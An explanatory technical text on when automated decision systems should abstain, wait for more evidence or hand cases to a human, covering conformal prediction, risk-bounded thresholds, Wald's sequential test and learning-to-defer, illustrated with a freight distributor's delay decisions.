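Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, replaces the single answer with a set of answers. The sets are large enough to contain the true answer at a rate the designer chooses. The system can answer when a set contains one answer and abstain when it contains several.

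*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) describes the usual method. For example, a system might have a target of 90% and 99 past shipments that the model did not see in training. It gives each shipment a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave "late" a probability of 80%, the score is 0.20 if the shipment was late and 0.80 if it was on time. The system then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $(99 + 1) \times 0.9 = 90$, which might be 0.72.

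For a new shipment, the set includes every outcome with a score of 0.72 or less, which means a probability of at least 28%. If the model gives "late" a probability of 55% and "on time" 45%, the set includes both outcomes and the system abstains. If the probabilities are 85% and 15%, the set includes only "late" and the system can decide.

The recipe works because the new shipment's score is as likely to fall in any one position among the 100 scores as in any other. It therefore lands in the first 90 positions at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the truth. This requires the old and new shipments to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it doesn't require the model's probabilities to be correct. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent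 draws from one population.

The 90% guarantee covers the sets on average, so the system may be right in fewer than 90% of the cases with a single outcome. Suppose that 60 of the next 100 shipments get both outcomes and 40 get one. A set with both outcomes can't miss. If ten sets miss, as the guarantee allows, all ten are among the 40 shipments that the system decides, and its selective risk is 25%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) therefore treats the error rate of single-outcome sets separately. It derives an exact expression for this rate, but the expression depends on how often single-outcome and empty sets will occur, which nobody knows in advance.

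The average can also hide poor results on some kinds of input. If the sets contain the correct answer for 94% of shipments on routine routes and 54% on a new route that carries a tenth of all shipments, the overall figure is still 90%.

Empty sets occur when the model is good. If the 90th smallest score had been 0.30, an outcome would have needed a probability of at least 70% to enter the set, so for a shipment at 55/45, neither outcome would have entered. The system should abstain in that case too.

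With only two outcomes, conformal prediction amounts to setting a threshold on the highest class probability, which is 72% in the first example. It can't fix a poor ranking. Prediction sets are more informative to the planner when there are many outcomes. If a set contains only the 13th and the 14th and the customer needs the part by the 20th, the planner would do the same thing for either date. The input isn't ambiguous, and a system that withholds every set with more than one member would waste the planner's time.

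Some newer methods try to make prediction sets more useful for selection. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) shapes the sets so that more cases get a single answer, but its guarantee still holds only on average across cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept cases and a second to set the size of their prediction sets, so its risk target applies to the accepted cases.

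### A threshold that keeps selective risk below a limit

A distributor that has promised at most 5% errors among automatic decisions needs a guarantee about those decisions specifically. Jürgens and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed this limit on new data if the distributor tries several thresholds on past shipments with known outcomes and keeps the lowest one with an error rate under 5%. They explain that a threshold may pass by luck, and that trying many thresholds makes this more likely.

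A 2017 algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk can choose the threshold for accepting shipments. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that, for a fixed threshold, the number of errors among accepted shipments follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses this count to calculate a plausible upper limit on the true error rate. The algorithm divides the permitted chance of failure among all the candidate thresholds, keeps those whose upper limit is below 5%, and picks the one that accepts the most shipments.

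Suppose the distributor wants to be 95% sure of keeping its error rate at or below 5%, and tries ten thresholds, each allowed a 0.5% chance of failing. The table shows how many errors a threshold can produce on past shipments and still qualify.

| Past shipments accepted | Errors allowed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | cannot qualify | – |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 12 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |

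A threshold that accepts 100 shipments can't qualify even if it makes no errors, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would get all 100 right about 0.6% of the time. To get the guarantee, a small firm must therefore either accept lower coverage, withholding many cases that it could have decided, or wait until it has more records.

The designer must fix the candidate thresholds before looking at the outcomes. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, does this for every combination of scoring method, threshold and sample size it considers. The 95% guarantee then covers all the combinations together, so the designer can compare several scoring methods on the same data and choose the best one.

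*LEC* (2025) instead guarantees that the error rate among accepted cases stays below the limit on average, over both the draw of past data and the new case. The error rate at a particular threshold could still exceed the limit for as long as the firm uses that threshold. For a promise to customers, the first kind of guarantee is safer.

Coverage is easier to control because measuring it requires only inputs, not outcomes, but the threshold must still be set on held-out data. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set an ordinary network's threshold to accept 75% of its own training images, it accepted only 64% of new ones, since networks are more confident about examples they were trained on. If the threshold is set on 1,000 new inputs, their formula puts true coverage within about 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

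### New conditions

Every guarantee so far assumes that new shipments resemble the old ones. Suppose that before a strike at the port, 85% of the containers that the model gave an 85% chance of arriving on time did so, but during the strike only 60% do. If the inputs contain no sign of the strike, the model still gives these containers an 85% chance, the prediction set still contains one outcome, and the system still makes decisions on as many containers as before. Its error rate on this group rises from 15% to 40%, but coverage stays the same, so tracking coverage would not reveal the problem.

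Rabanser and Papernot measured this kind of failure on artificially damaged photographs and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. As the damage grew worse, the classifiers fell further below the best accuracy any ranking could have achieved at each level of coverage. The networks were confident in wrong answers, so they no longer kept only the easy cases.

One remedy is to keep checking the risk after launch. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) computes an upper bound on selective risk over a moving window of recent cases. An ordinary 95% bound, recomputed every day, will eventually fail by chance. This bound accounts for the repeated checks, so under the paper's assumptions it holds at all times simultaneously with the stated probability. Computing it requires outcomes, so if a voyage takes five weeks, the distributor learns about the first mistakes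 five weeks late.

Checks on the inputs are faster because they don't require waiting for a ship to dock. A distance score can show that this week's containers are unlike those in the training records. In a small artificial test, Liu and colleagues trained a network on two overlapping groups of points, then added a third group. Entropy thresholds rejected the third group only after excluding most of the data, whereas their gambling network rejected it about as early as the points on the boundary between the known groups. An input check can't detect the strike if the inputs haven't changed, so the distributor needs a new source of data, such as port notices, or a person who can tighten the threshold by hand.

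Rabanser and Papernot also recommend adapting the model to the new conditions, or giving more weight to past cases that resemble them. They measured the damage from changed conditions but didn't test how much of it these remedies would undo.

### Poor probabilities

Wrong probabilities affect each method differently. Thresholds derived from costs, such as the 5% and 75% limits for the distributor's reviews, become unreliable because the system compares the model's probabilities directly with them. Conformal sets keep their average guarantee but become less useful. If the model is often confidently wrong, the 90th smallest score might be 0.95. Every outcome with a probability of at least 5% then enters the set, so the system abstains even on a shipment with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A threshold with a risk guarantee also stays valid, but coverage falls.

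Rescaling the probabilities helps with the first problem but rarely improves the ranking, and some versions make it worse. One common method sorts scores into bins and gives every case in a bin the same value. Two containers scored at 72% and 79% may end up with the same value, so the system can only choose between them at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using this method for selection.

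A well-calibrated model can still rank its predictions badly, as with the ten containers that all got 70% confidence. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to its predictions for two carriers with equal traffic, but is right 95% of the time for the first carrier and 65% for the second. Rescaling the confidence scores can't separate the two groups, but a second model could if it were given the carrier's name and trained to predict the first model's errors. The system could then make decisions on the first carrier's containers with an error rate of 5%.

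The distributor can test whether a second model predicts the errors better than the confidence score does. If it does, the ranking has room for improvement. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the networks that could reliably predict their own errors were the ensembles and those trained with a method that relabels uncertain examples during training. Both methods also improved the ranking.

### Labels that hide disagreement

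Many labels, unlike arrival times, record somebody's judgement. Suppose five planners read 100 emails from carriers and split three to two on whether each one announces a delay. The database keeps only the majority's answer. A network can learn to predict that answer with near certainty, and it will appear accurate and well calibrated when tested against the same database. Neither the training data nor the test data shows that the emails were ambiguous.

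Rabanser and Papernot tested how such cases affect selection by running networks on versions of two image collections that people had relabelled. They compared the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the most disagreement, and found that accuracy was lower across the range of coverage when disagreement was greater. They recommend collecting several labels per case and using training methods that tolerate wrong labels. For the emails, the database would keep all five answers, and the network would learn the planners' 60% and 40% split instead of treating one answer as certain.

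A TBD label also preserves some of the doubt, but people can disagree about when evidence is insufficient. Chandrasekaran did not measure agreement on the new labels, relying instead on the agreement figures for the original sentence collections. One more round of training on 323 difficult examples, many involving negation, swapped numbers or hedged statements, reduced confident mistakes. The error rate at a confidence threshold of 85% fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, while the average F1 on the test set stayed at 0.825.

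## When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

A confidence threshold is applied only to the evidence available now, but a container that is too uncertain to decide on Monday may be easy to decide by Tuesday night, before the last flight leaves on Wednesday. Whether the planner should wait depends on what the new evidence could change and which options will be gone by the time it arrives.

### Wald's sequential test

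The classical treatment comes from quality control. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test with no fixed number of observations. After each observation, the inspector either decides or takes another. The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other. For a container that is either late or on time, the ratio after $t$ reports is

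$$\Lambda_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{P(\text{report}_i \mid \text{late})}{P(\text{report}_i \mid \text{on time})}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the share of on-time containers that the system is allowed to label late, and $\beta$ the share of late containers that it is allowed to label on time. The system labels a container late once $\Lambda_t$ rises to about $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, and on time once $\Lambda_t$ falls to about $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. While $\Lambda_t$ is between these thresholds, the system waits for another report.

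With 5% errors of each kind, the bounds on the likelihood ratio are $0.95/0.05 = 19$ and $0.05/0.95 = 1/19$. Suppose each source reports a delay for 75% of late containers and 25% of punctual ones. Each report of a delay then multiplies the ratio by 3, and each report of "on time" divides it by 3. Starting from a ratio of 1, three agreeing reports bring it to 27 or 1/27, which is past a bound, so the system decides. If the reports disagree, the system continues collecting them until one answer is three reports ahead.

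About 44% of containers need only three reports, and the average is 5.6. The system gets 3.6% of containers wrong. A planner who always collected nine reports and followed the majority would be wrong more often, 4.9% of the time. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that this proof covers the test with exact bounds, but the simple formulas only approximate those bounds. The formulas assume that the ratio lands exactly on a bound. Here it jumps from 9 to 27, past the bound of 19, so the error rate is 3.6% instead of 5%. In other cases one of the two error rates can exceed its target, because the formulas guarantee only that the two rates add up to no more than 10%. Bounds of 20 and 1/20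 guarantee that each rate stays within 5%. For these containers the change makes no difference, because 27 is above both 19 and 20.

Two other assumptions matter more to a distributor. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the reports are independent. If the carrier's website, its local agent and a tracking service all copy the same estimate, their three reports count as one, and the combined ratio is 3. The test also leaves out how common delays are. If only one container in ten is late, the odds of a delay start at 1 to 9, and a ratio of 27 raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. At the distributor's costs, that makes booking the flight only just as cheap as a review.

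### Deadlines

Wald's test can continue for as long as the reports keep disagreeing. Suppose only five reports can arrive before the last flight. After five reports, 32% of the containers are still undecided, with one answer ahead by a single report. If the system chooses the answer that is ahead, it gets a quarter of these containers wrong, and its error rate over all containers is 10.4%.

Following the majority of all five reports would give the same answers, because once three reports on a container agree, the other two can't change the majority. Stopping early has therefore saved the distributor about one report per container but hasn't prevented any errors. Accuracy depends on how much evidence can arrive before the deadline.

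*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) covers the extreme case, where the deadline is fixed and deciding early has no added benefit. The optimal test for normally distributed measurements then never declares a finding before the deadline, and becomes the ordinary test that uses the whole sample. So when gathering evidence has no drawback and every option stays open, the planner should wait until Wednesday.

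Gathering evidence usually takes some effort, if only a planner's phone call, so the bounds should move as the deadline approaches. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) analyses tests with a cap on the number of observations and finds that the upper bound falls or stays the same as the cap gets closer. In the container example, if "late" is two reports ahead and only one more can arrive, that report can't reverse the lead, so there is no reason to wait for it. With unlimited time, the same lead would not have been enough to stop.

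Some options can disappear at unpredictable times. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gradually learns a job candidate's ability while a rival may hire the candidate at any moment. Apart from degenerate cases, rejecting the candidate early never helps, because the company loses nothing by continuing to watch. It only has to make any job offer before the rival hires the candidate. Similarly, the planner doesn't need to rule out the flight before the last moment, but may need to book early if the seats could sell out.

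Campbell and colleagues also assume that strong candidates disappear at least as fast as weak ones. When strong candidates disappear faster, the fact that a candidate is still available is evidence that they are weak. If rivals hire half of the strong candidates in a week but only a tenth of the weak ones, a candidate who looked 50% likely to be strong on Monday is only 36% likely to be strong if still available a week later. The bar for making an offer therefore changes over time, and under Campbell and colleagues' general assumptions it needn't always move in the same direction.

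### What the next report is worth

A report is worth waiting for only if it could change what the planner does. To calculate how much waiting is worth, we use total costs of $2,000 for any flight and $12,000 for a delay without one. The earlier $10,000 figure was the cost of the delay minus the cost of the flight that would have prevented it. The planner should still book a flight when the chance of delay is above one in six.

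Take a container at exactly one in six, where flying and not flying both have an expected bill of $2,000. A berth report on Tuesday will be right three times in four. With probability 1/3 it will announce a delay, which raises the chance to 37.5%, and the planner will book the flight for $2,000. With probability 2/3 it will say "on time", which lowers the chance to 6.25%, and the planner will take a risk worth $750. The expected bill is

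$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2{,}000 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 750 \approx 1{,}167$$

so the report is worth about $833.

At a 50% chance of delay, the same report has no value for this decision, because the planner would book the flight whether the report raised the probability to 75% or lowered it to 25%. If no other report is coming, a system that waits whenever the probability is near 50% would wait here for no benefit.

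If two reports can arrive before the flight, however, the planner should wait for both. There is a 31% chance that both reports are "on time", in which case the chance of delay falls to 10% and not flying saves $800. The pair is worth $250, although the first report alone is worth nothing. A system that looks only one report ahead would therefore commit too early.

### Information gain against delay cost

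The flight example has so far assumed that the fare is the same on Monday and Wednesday and that there are no other options. Liu and colleagues model decisions in which options expire as a Maturing Markov Decision Process. A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the present situation contains everything relevant to the next step. In the maturing kind, each stage reveals new information and permanently removes at least one option.

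At any stage, the planner has expiring actions, which it must take now or never, and persistent actions, which will still be available at the next stage. For the distributor on Monday, using the truck from the sister warehouse is an expiring action, while booking the flight and deciding against it are both persistent. Ending the stage without committing to anything also counts as an expiring action.

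The analysis compares three ways of handling the persistent actions, each with the best possible continuation afterwards:

- $J_{\text{now}}$ is the value of taking the best one today.
- $J_{\text{delay}}$ is the value of choosing one today but carrying it out at the next stage.
- $J_{\text{adapt}}$ is the value of waiting for the new information and then choosing.

The information gain is $\delta = J_{\text{adapt}} - J_{\text{delay}}$. It can't be negative, because a planner who sees the report can always ignore it. The delay cost $c$ is an upper limit on what the planner can lose by postponing any one of these actions, so $J_{\text{now}} - J_{\text{delay}} \le c$. Subtracting gives

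$$J_{\text{adapt}} - J_{\text{now}} \ge \delta - c$$

If $c \le \delta$, waiting is at least as good as taking any persistent action today, so an optimal choice lies among the expiring actions, which include ending the stage. Liu and colleagues call this the Expiring-Actions-First Principle. It doesn't mean that the planner should take an action just because it is about to expire.

In the example at one in six, the flight costs the same on both days, so $c$ is zero and $\delta$ is $833. The planner can therefore ignore the Monday flight and compare only the truck with waiting. Waiting has an expected cost of $1,167, so a truck that is certain to bring the parts is worth sending at $900 but not at $1,500.

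Now suppose the flight costs $s$ more on Wednesday. The delay cost is $s$, and the information gain shrinks to $833 - s/3$, because the planner pays the surcharge in one case out of three. The condition $c \le \delta$ holds up to a surcharge of $625, but waiting stays cheaper than committing on Monday until the surcharge reaches $2,500. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because $c$ includes the full surcharge even though the planner usually won't need the flight.

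When $c$ is larger than $\delta$, a second theorem applies, under which the choice includes all expiring actions and only those persistent actions worth more than the best expiring one. Restricting the choice to expiring actions reduces value by at most $c - \delta$ at that step.

Estimating the delay cost $c$ is the hard part in practice. Liu and colleagues caution that $c$ can be above zero even when there is no fee for waiting. By Wednesday the aircraft may be full, the reviewer may have a backlog, or the supplier may be slow to reply, and $c$ should account for all of these possibilities.

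### The cheap supplier and the flexible one

Liu and colleagues tested the principle on their replenishment example, in which a simulated shop orders stock every week for thirteen weeks. Weekly demand is 42, 84 or 126 units with equal probability. On Monday the shop has a coarse forecast of the following week's demand, which is right 58% of the time. On Thursday it receives a refined forecast, which is right 80% of the time.

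The regular supplier takes orders only on Monday and charges 1.0 per unit. The flexible supplier charges 1.5 per unit on either day, up to a weekly limit. Both deliver the following Monday. Each unit sells for 6 and costs 0.5 a day to store, and each unit of unmet demand incurs a penalty of 3. Postponing a flexible order costs nothing because the price and delivery date are the same on either day, so $c = 0$.

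The experiment used two systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. One could order from either supplier on Monday, while the other had to wait until Thursday to place flexible orders. Each was trained ten times from scratch and then tested on 200 new simulated seasons. The intervals below reflect differences between training runs.

| Comparison | Gain in profit | 95% interval |
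|---|---|---|
| Required waiting, two reviews a week | 132.5 | 56.6 to 213.0 |
| Required waiting, daily reviews | 214.6 | 95.8 to 350.6 |
| Refined forecast, unrestricted system | 286.1 | 218.3 to 347.7 |
| Refined forecast, waiting system | 354.5 | 298.5 to 409.8 |

With two reviews a week, the waiting system earned 2,514 on average and the unrestricted one 2,382, a difference of about 6%. The daily version makes seven smaller decisions a week, and part of each supplier's capacity expires as the week goes on. Its result comes from training for two and a half times as long. With the shorter training, the gap between the two systems was 2,494, largely because one of the ten unrestricted runs ended with a loss of about 16,000.

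The refined forecast was worth 68.4 more to the waiting system than to the unrestricted one, with an interval from 3.0 to 136.2. This is weak evidence that waiting and better forecasts reinforce each other, because Liu and colleagues chose the 80% accuracy level after trying several on the same test seasons, and at 75% and 85% the interval includes zero.

### Better decisions or easier training?

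The 132.5 is a gain in training efficiency, not the value of waiting. The unrestricted system could also leave its flexible orders until Thursday, so its best possible plan is at least as good as the other system's. It did worse because it had more options to explore and only about 100,000 practice steps in which to learn that early flexible orders were pointless.

In the other comparison, the refined forecast adds 286 to 355, which reflects the value of better-informed decisions. Even when the researchers withheld that forecast, the waiting system was ahead by 64.1 (interval 20.2 to 107.1), which again suggests that learning was easier.

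A second simulation, of a firm moving cash between five accounts, supports this reading. The waiting rule raised the trained system's return by 117.7. It also raised the return of a program that chose at random by 69.5, because the program had fewer bad choices available. A conventional optimiser, which calculates its transfers from the forecasts, made the same transfers with or without the rule. With ten accounts, the rule raised the optimiser's return slightly, by 10.0, so the benefit isn't confined to systems that learn by trial and error.

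Liu and colleagues then made waiting expensive by adding a surcharge to flexible orders placed on Thursday and cutting the regular supplier's capacity to 60 units. For the last ordering week, they could calculate the best decision exactly in 12 starting situations with different stock levels and forecasts. When the surcharge is below about 0.539 per unit, a little over a third of the flexible supplier's price, leaving all flexible orders until Thursday is optimal in all 12 situations. Above that, placing some flexible orders early becomes optimal, first in situations with an empty warehouse and a medium or high forecast.

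| Surcharge per unit | Situations that need an early flexible order | Exact loss from always waiting, last week | Trained system's gain from always waiting, whole season (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 12 | 0 | 43.0 (−21.1 to 98.9) |
| 0.5 | 0 of 12 | 0 | 179.0 (127.8 to 237.8) |
| 1 | 6 of 12 | 2.6 | 209.9 (160.4 to 258.7) |
| 2 | 6 of 12 | 10.8 | 52.0 (14.7 to 88.7) |
| 3 | 7 of 12 | 22.6 | −91.2 (−120.5 to −57.6) |

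The last two columns cover different periods, so you can compare the signs of their values but not the sizes. At a surcharge of 1, always waiting is already wrong in half the situations, yet the trained system that followed this rule earned more than the unrestricted one. A firm that judged the rule only by its trained system's profit would wrongly conclude that waiting was still right at some prices.

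A more careful version of the system kept only the early flexible orders that a calculation couldn't rule out. In the last-week problem with no surcharge, it did slightly worse than always waiting, by 1.9. It did better by 1.3 at a surcharge of 1 and by 22.3 at a surcharge of 3.

In one of the 12 situations, the shop has 60 units in stock, a high forecast and a surcharge of 1. The better plan is to order 60 regular and 16.8 flexible units on Monday and top up on Thursday if necessary. This plan is worth 219.7, compared with at most 214.6 for any plan without an early flexible order. The shop will probably need those 16.8 units whatever the refined forecast is, so waiting to order them would only add the surcharge, but it still waits before ordering any more. A decision about quantity can be split in this way, which isn't possible when the choice is between one flight and none.

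All the prices and demand levels are invented. The same paper also has evidence from a real cash-management operation with 27 accounts. Over 94 past business days, the proposed system would have raised net income by 8.25% (interval 3.8% to 12.7%) compared with what the firm actually did. This compares two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of waiting.

### Waiting on the road

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) studies a case where waiting for more evidence takes seconds, rather than the days it takes with forecasts. Cars broadcast reports of accidents, floods and blocked lanes, and a car further back must decide before it reaches the spot whether to take another route. Some of the reports are mistaken, and others are deliberately false. The proposed system, CREST, can delay its decision while more reports arrive. The evidence comes from a simulation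 of 150 cars on a street grid two kilometres square.

Each report gets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which is the product of the sender's trust score, its closeness to the reported hazard, and the freshness of the report. CREST divides its belief among "hazard", "no hazard" and "don't know", with shares $A$, $N$ and $U$ that add up to 1. Before any reports, $U = 1$. A report of a hazard with weight $w$ then changes the shares as follows:

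$$(A,\; N,\; U) \;\rightarrow\; \big(A + wU,\;\; (1-w)N,\;\; (1-w)U + wN\big)$$

A report of a hazard moves a share $w$ of the "don't know" belief to "hazard", and the same share of the "no hazard" belief to "don't know". A report of no hazard does the same with "hazard" and "no hazard" swapped. This is Yager's rule, which turns conflict into ignorance. The better-known Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and scales up what remains.

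The difference is largest when two trustworthy sources contradict each other, for example when a report of a hazard has a weight of 0.90 and a report of no hazard has a weight of 0.85.

| Rule | Hazard | No hazard | Don't know | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yager | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Dempster | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

CREST decides "hazard" when the margin, $A - N$, reaches 0.10 and "no hazard" when it falls to −0.10. Between those values, it waits and checks again every second. With these two reports, CREST waits under Yager's rule but would decide under Dempster's rule with the same threshold. If another car then reports the hazard with a weight of 0.4, the margin under Yager's rule rises to 0.40, and CREST decides "hazard".

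One weakness of the rule is that its result depends on the order of the reports, because later reports count for more. If both reports of a hazard arrive before the denial, the margin is only 0.09 and the car keeps waiting, although the evidence is identical. The rule also treats conflicting reports and an absence of reports alike, as "don't know". That does no harm as long as the response to either is to wait, but a system that could also ask questions would need to tell them apart.

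The threshold of 0.10 is low enough that one fresh report from a trusted car near the hazard is sufficient for a decision, so CREST stays undecided to the end in only about 5% of the cases where it has received any report. The threshold gives some protection against deliberately false reports, because a single report can't move the margin by more than its weight. False reports need a combined weight of at least 0.20 to turn a firm correct decision into a firm wrong one.

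To test waiting fairly, Abasıkeleş-Turgut compared CREST with a forced rule that was identical except for a threshold of zero, which made a car decide on the first report it had. In simulations of 43 combinations of attack and share of liars, with 20 runs each, the decision error was 0.047 with waiting and 0.072 without. Waiting was better in all 43 combinations. CREST also did much better than two complete systems from earlier research, but the forced rule is the cleaner comparison because one of those systems didn't behave in the simulation as its own paper describes.

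Still, the decision error makes any system that abstains look better than it is, because this measure leaves out cases that stay undecided, even though the driver has to do something in those cases.

### The choice of fallback

If a car reaches the hazard zone before CREST has decided, it needs a fallback. Abasıkeleş-Turgut tried three: "no action" keeps the car on its route, "best guess" follows whichever answer is ahead, however narrowly, and "caution" takes the detour. CREST's decisions before the deadline are the same under all three, so they differ only in the undecided cases.

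| Rule | Missed hazards per 1,000 real ones | Needless detours per 1,000 false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Forced decision, no waiting | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Wait, then no action | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Wait, then best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Wait, then caution | 84.5 | 123.2 |

Waiting and then making the best guess is the only option that beats the forced rule on both missed hazards and needless detours, avoiding 4% of the former and 15% of the latter. These reductions are a fairer measure of what waiting achieved than the drop in decision error from 0.072 to 0.047, which makes the gain look larger.

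Waiting helped because more reports came in while the car could still turn off. A car makes its decision in a zone about 75 metres deep, and the simulated witnesses repeat their reports every five seconds. On average, cars using CREST chose a detour only about one metre later than cars using the forced rule. In Liu and colleagues' terms, waiting produced a meaningful information gain with a delay cost close to zero.

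Waiting no longer helps at the edge of the hazard zone, because the chance to take the detour is about to end and no further report can arrive in time to matter. A car that does nothing at this point ignores evidence that is too weak for a firm decision but still right about three times in four. In the table, about 52 of 1,000 real hazards left the car undecided, and its best guess was right for 41 of them. Of 1,000 false hazards, about 57 left it undecided, and its best guess was right for 42.

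The same is true of containers with five reports. Even when a container is undecided, one answer is still favored 3 to 1. The distributor misses 10% of delays if it acts on the more likely answer, and 34% if it books no flight for any undecided container.

Taking no action on undecided cases does less harm when there are few of them. With 300 cars in the simulation, reports were plentiful and only 1.8% of cases stayed undecided. Waiting and then taking no action missed 6 more hazards per 1,000 than the forced rule, down from 37 with 150 cars. Using the best guess instead still produced fewer errors of both kinds than the forced rule. This part of the study had only ten runs for each combination, too few for the planned statistical test to detect anything, so the claim rests on tests that Abasıkeleş-Turgut added afterwards.

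More time doesn't help if the extra evidence is false. The decision error was highest when lying cars claimed to be right next to the hazard, which gave their reports a high weight. With a quarter of the cars lying, the error reached 0.075 and 0.097 in the two versions of this attack, compared with 0.027 to 0.043 in the other attacks. In the simulation, every message within range arrives. If some were lost, more cars would be undecided at the deadline, and the choice of fallback would matter more.

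The best fallback also depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common real hazards are. If half of reported hazards are real, caution is better than the best guess when missing a hazard is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless detour. If only one in ten is real, missing a hazard has to be about 33 times as bad.

None of the three fallbacks takes these costs into account, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut leaves a cost-based choice to future work. The distributor already has what it needs to make one: on Wednesday, when no more reports are coming and there is no time for a review, the planner can apply the one-in-six threshold to every container still undecided.

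## Do people decide better when the system hands a case over?

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every withheld case, regardless of how well the reviewer handles cases of that kind. Research on learning to defer replaces this fixed penalty with an estimate of how well a person will do on the case at hand.

### The handover rule

For a case $x$, let $L_{\text{model}}(x)$ be the expected loss if the system decides, $L_{\text{person}}(x)$ the expected loss if the person decides, and $c(x)$ the cost of asking. The system should hand the case over when

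$$L_{\text{person}}(x) + c(x) < L_{\text{model}}(x)$$

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove a simple version of the rule, which assumes that asking the person carries no penalty and that all errors are equally bad. Under these assumptions, the system hands over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) show in *Predict Responsibly*, the paper that introduced learning to defer, that the rule reduces to Chow's if the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

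Low confidence in the model's answer is therefore not enough reason to hand a case to a person. Suppose containers E and F both have a 30% chance of delay. E is stuck in a queue at a port where the reviewer knows the terminal manager. F will be late if the dockworkers vote to strike, and nobody knows how they will vote. Given the distributor's costs, the best decision without a review is to book the flight.

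| | Container E | Container F |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of delay | 30% | 30% |
| Reviewer wrong in | 5% of such cases | 30% of such cases |
| Expected cost of booking the flight | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Expected cost of a review | $720 | $1,820 |

The system should hand over E and book the flight for F, but any rule based only on the model's probability must treat the two cases the same way.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it would normally pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

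In practice, some cases are hard for both people and the model. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed people wildlife photographs that a model had left unclassified because its confidence was too low, and asked whether each contained an animal. Without seeing the model's answer, people were right 66.3% of the time when that answer was correct and 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was wrong.

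### Training the predictor and the handover rule together

Madras and colleagues train a network with two outputs for each case, a prediction and a probability $\pi$ of handing over. The loss on a past case is

$$(1-\pi)\,\ell_{\text{model}} + \pi\,\ell_{\text{person}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{model}}$ and $\ell_{\text{person}}$ measure how badly each did on it. Training raises $\pi$ on the kinds of case where the person did better and lowers it where the model did. Ordinary training for abstention has a constant in place of $\ell_{\text{person}}$.

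Real records of human decisions were hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated the person. In one test, the task was predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend. The simulated person was a second model that had an extra fact about each defendant, and the researchers made it unreliable on younger defendants by reversing 30% of those decisions. The system learned to hand over fewer cases with younger defendants and more with older ones. Its best versions were more accurate than an ordinary model, which was more accurate than the simulated person. A pair of thresholds on the model's score couldn't have adapted like this, because the score doesn't indicate a defendant's age.

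Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "hand over" as one more possible answer. A network that predicts "late" or "on time" gets a third output, and it divides a total share of 1 among the three. If $s_y$ is the share on the true answer and $s_\perp$ the share on handing over, the loss on a past case is

$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{person was right}]\,\log s_\perp$$

The second term counts only when the person got the case right, so the network learns to hand over from those cases. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each share becomes proportional to the probability that its option is right. If a container is 60% likely to be late and the reviewer is right on 80% of such cases, the shares are 33% for "late", 22% for "on time" and 44% for handing over, so the container goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer is right on only 50%, the shares are 40%, 27% and 33%, and the system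 answers "late".

Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the optimal handover rule, and that a version of the earlier loss extended to many answers lacks this property. In their image test, that version learned never to hand a case over. As the classifier fit the training images more closely, the classifier's loss fell towards zero while the person's loss did not change.

A simpler approach is to train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compare the two. Joint training helps when the predictor can't do well on every case, because it lets the predictor specialise in the cases the person gets wrong. In a simulation with very simple models, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). With only 2,000 training images, joint training was 70.1% accurate and separate training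 62.3%. On a collection of offensive and harmless tweets, they were about equal, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

### Data on human decisions

For each past case, both training methods need the input, the true outcome and the person's decision. A distributor will usually have the shipping file and the arrival date. The planner's judgement is harder to recover, since a planner may have booked a flight because stock was low, even though the container looked punctual. The distributor may have to ask planners to label a sample of containers "late" or "on time" before they see any prediction.

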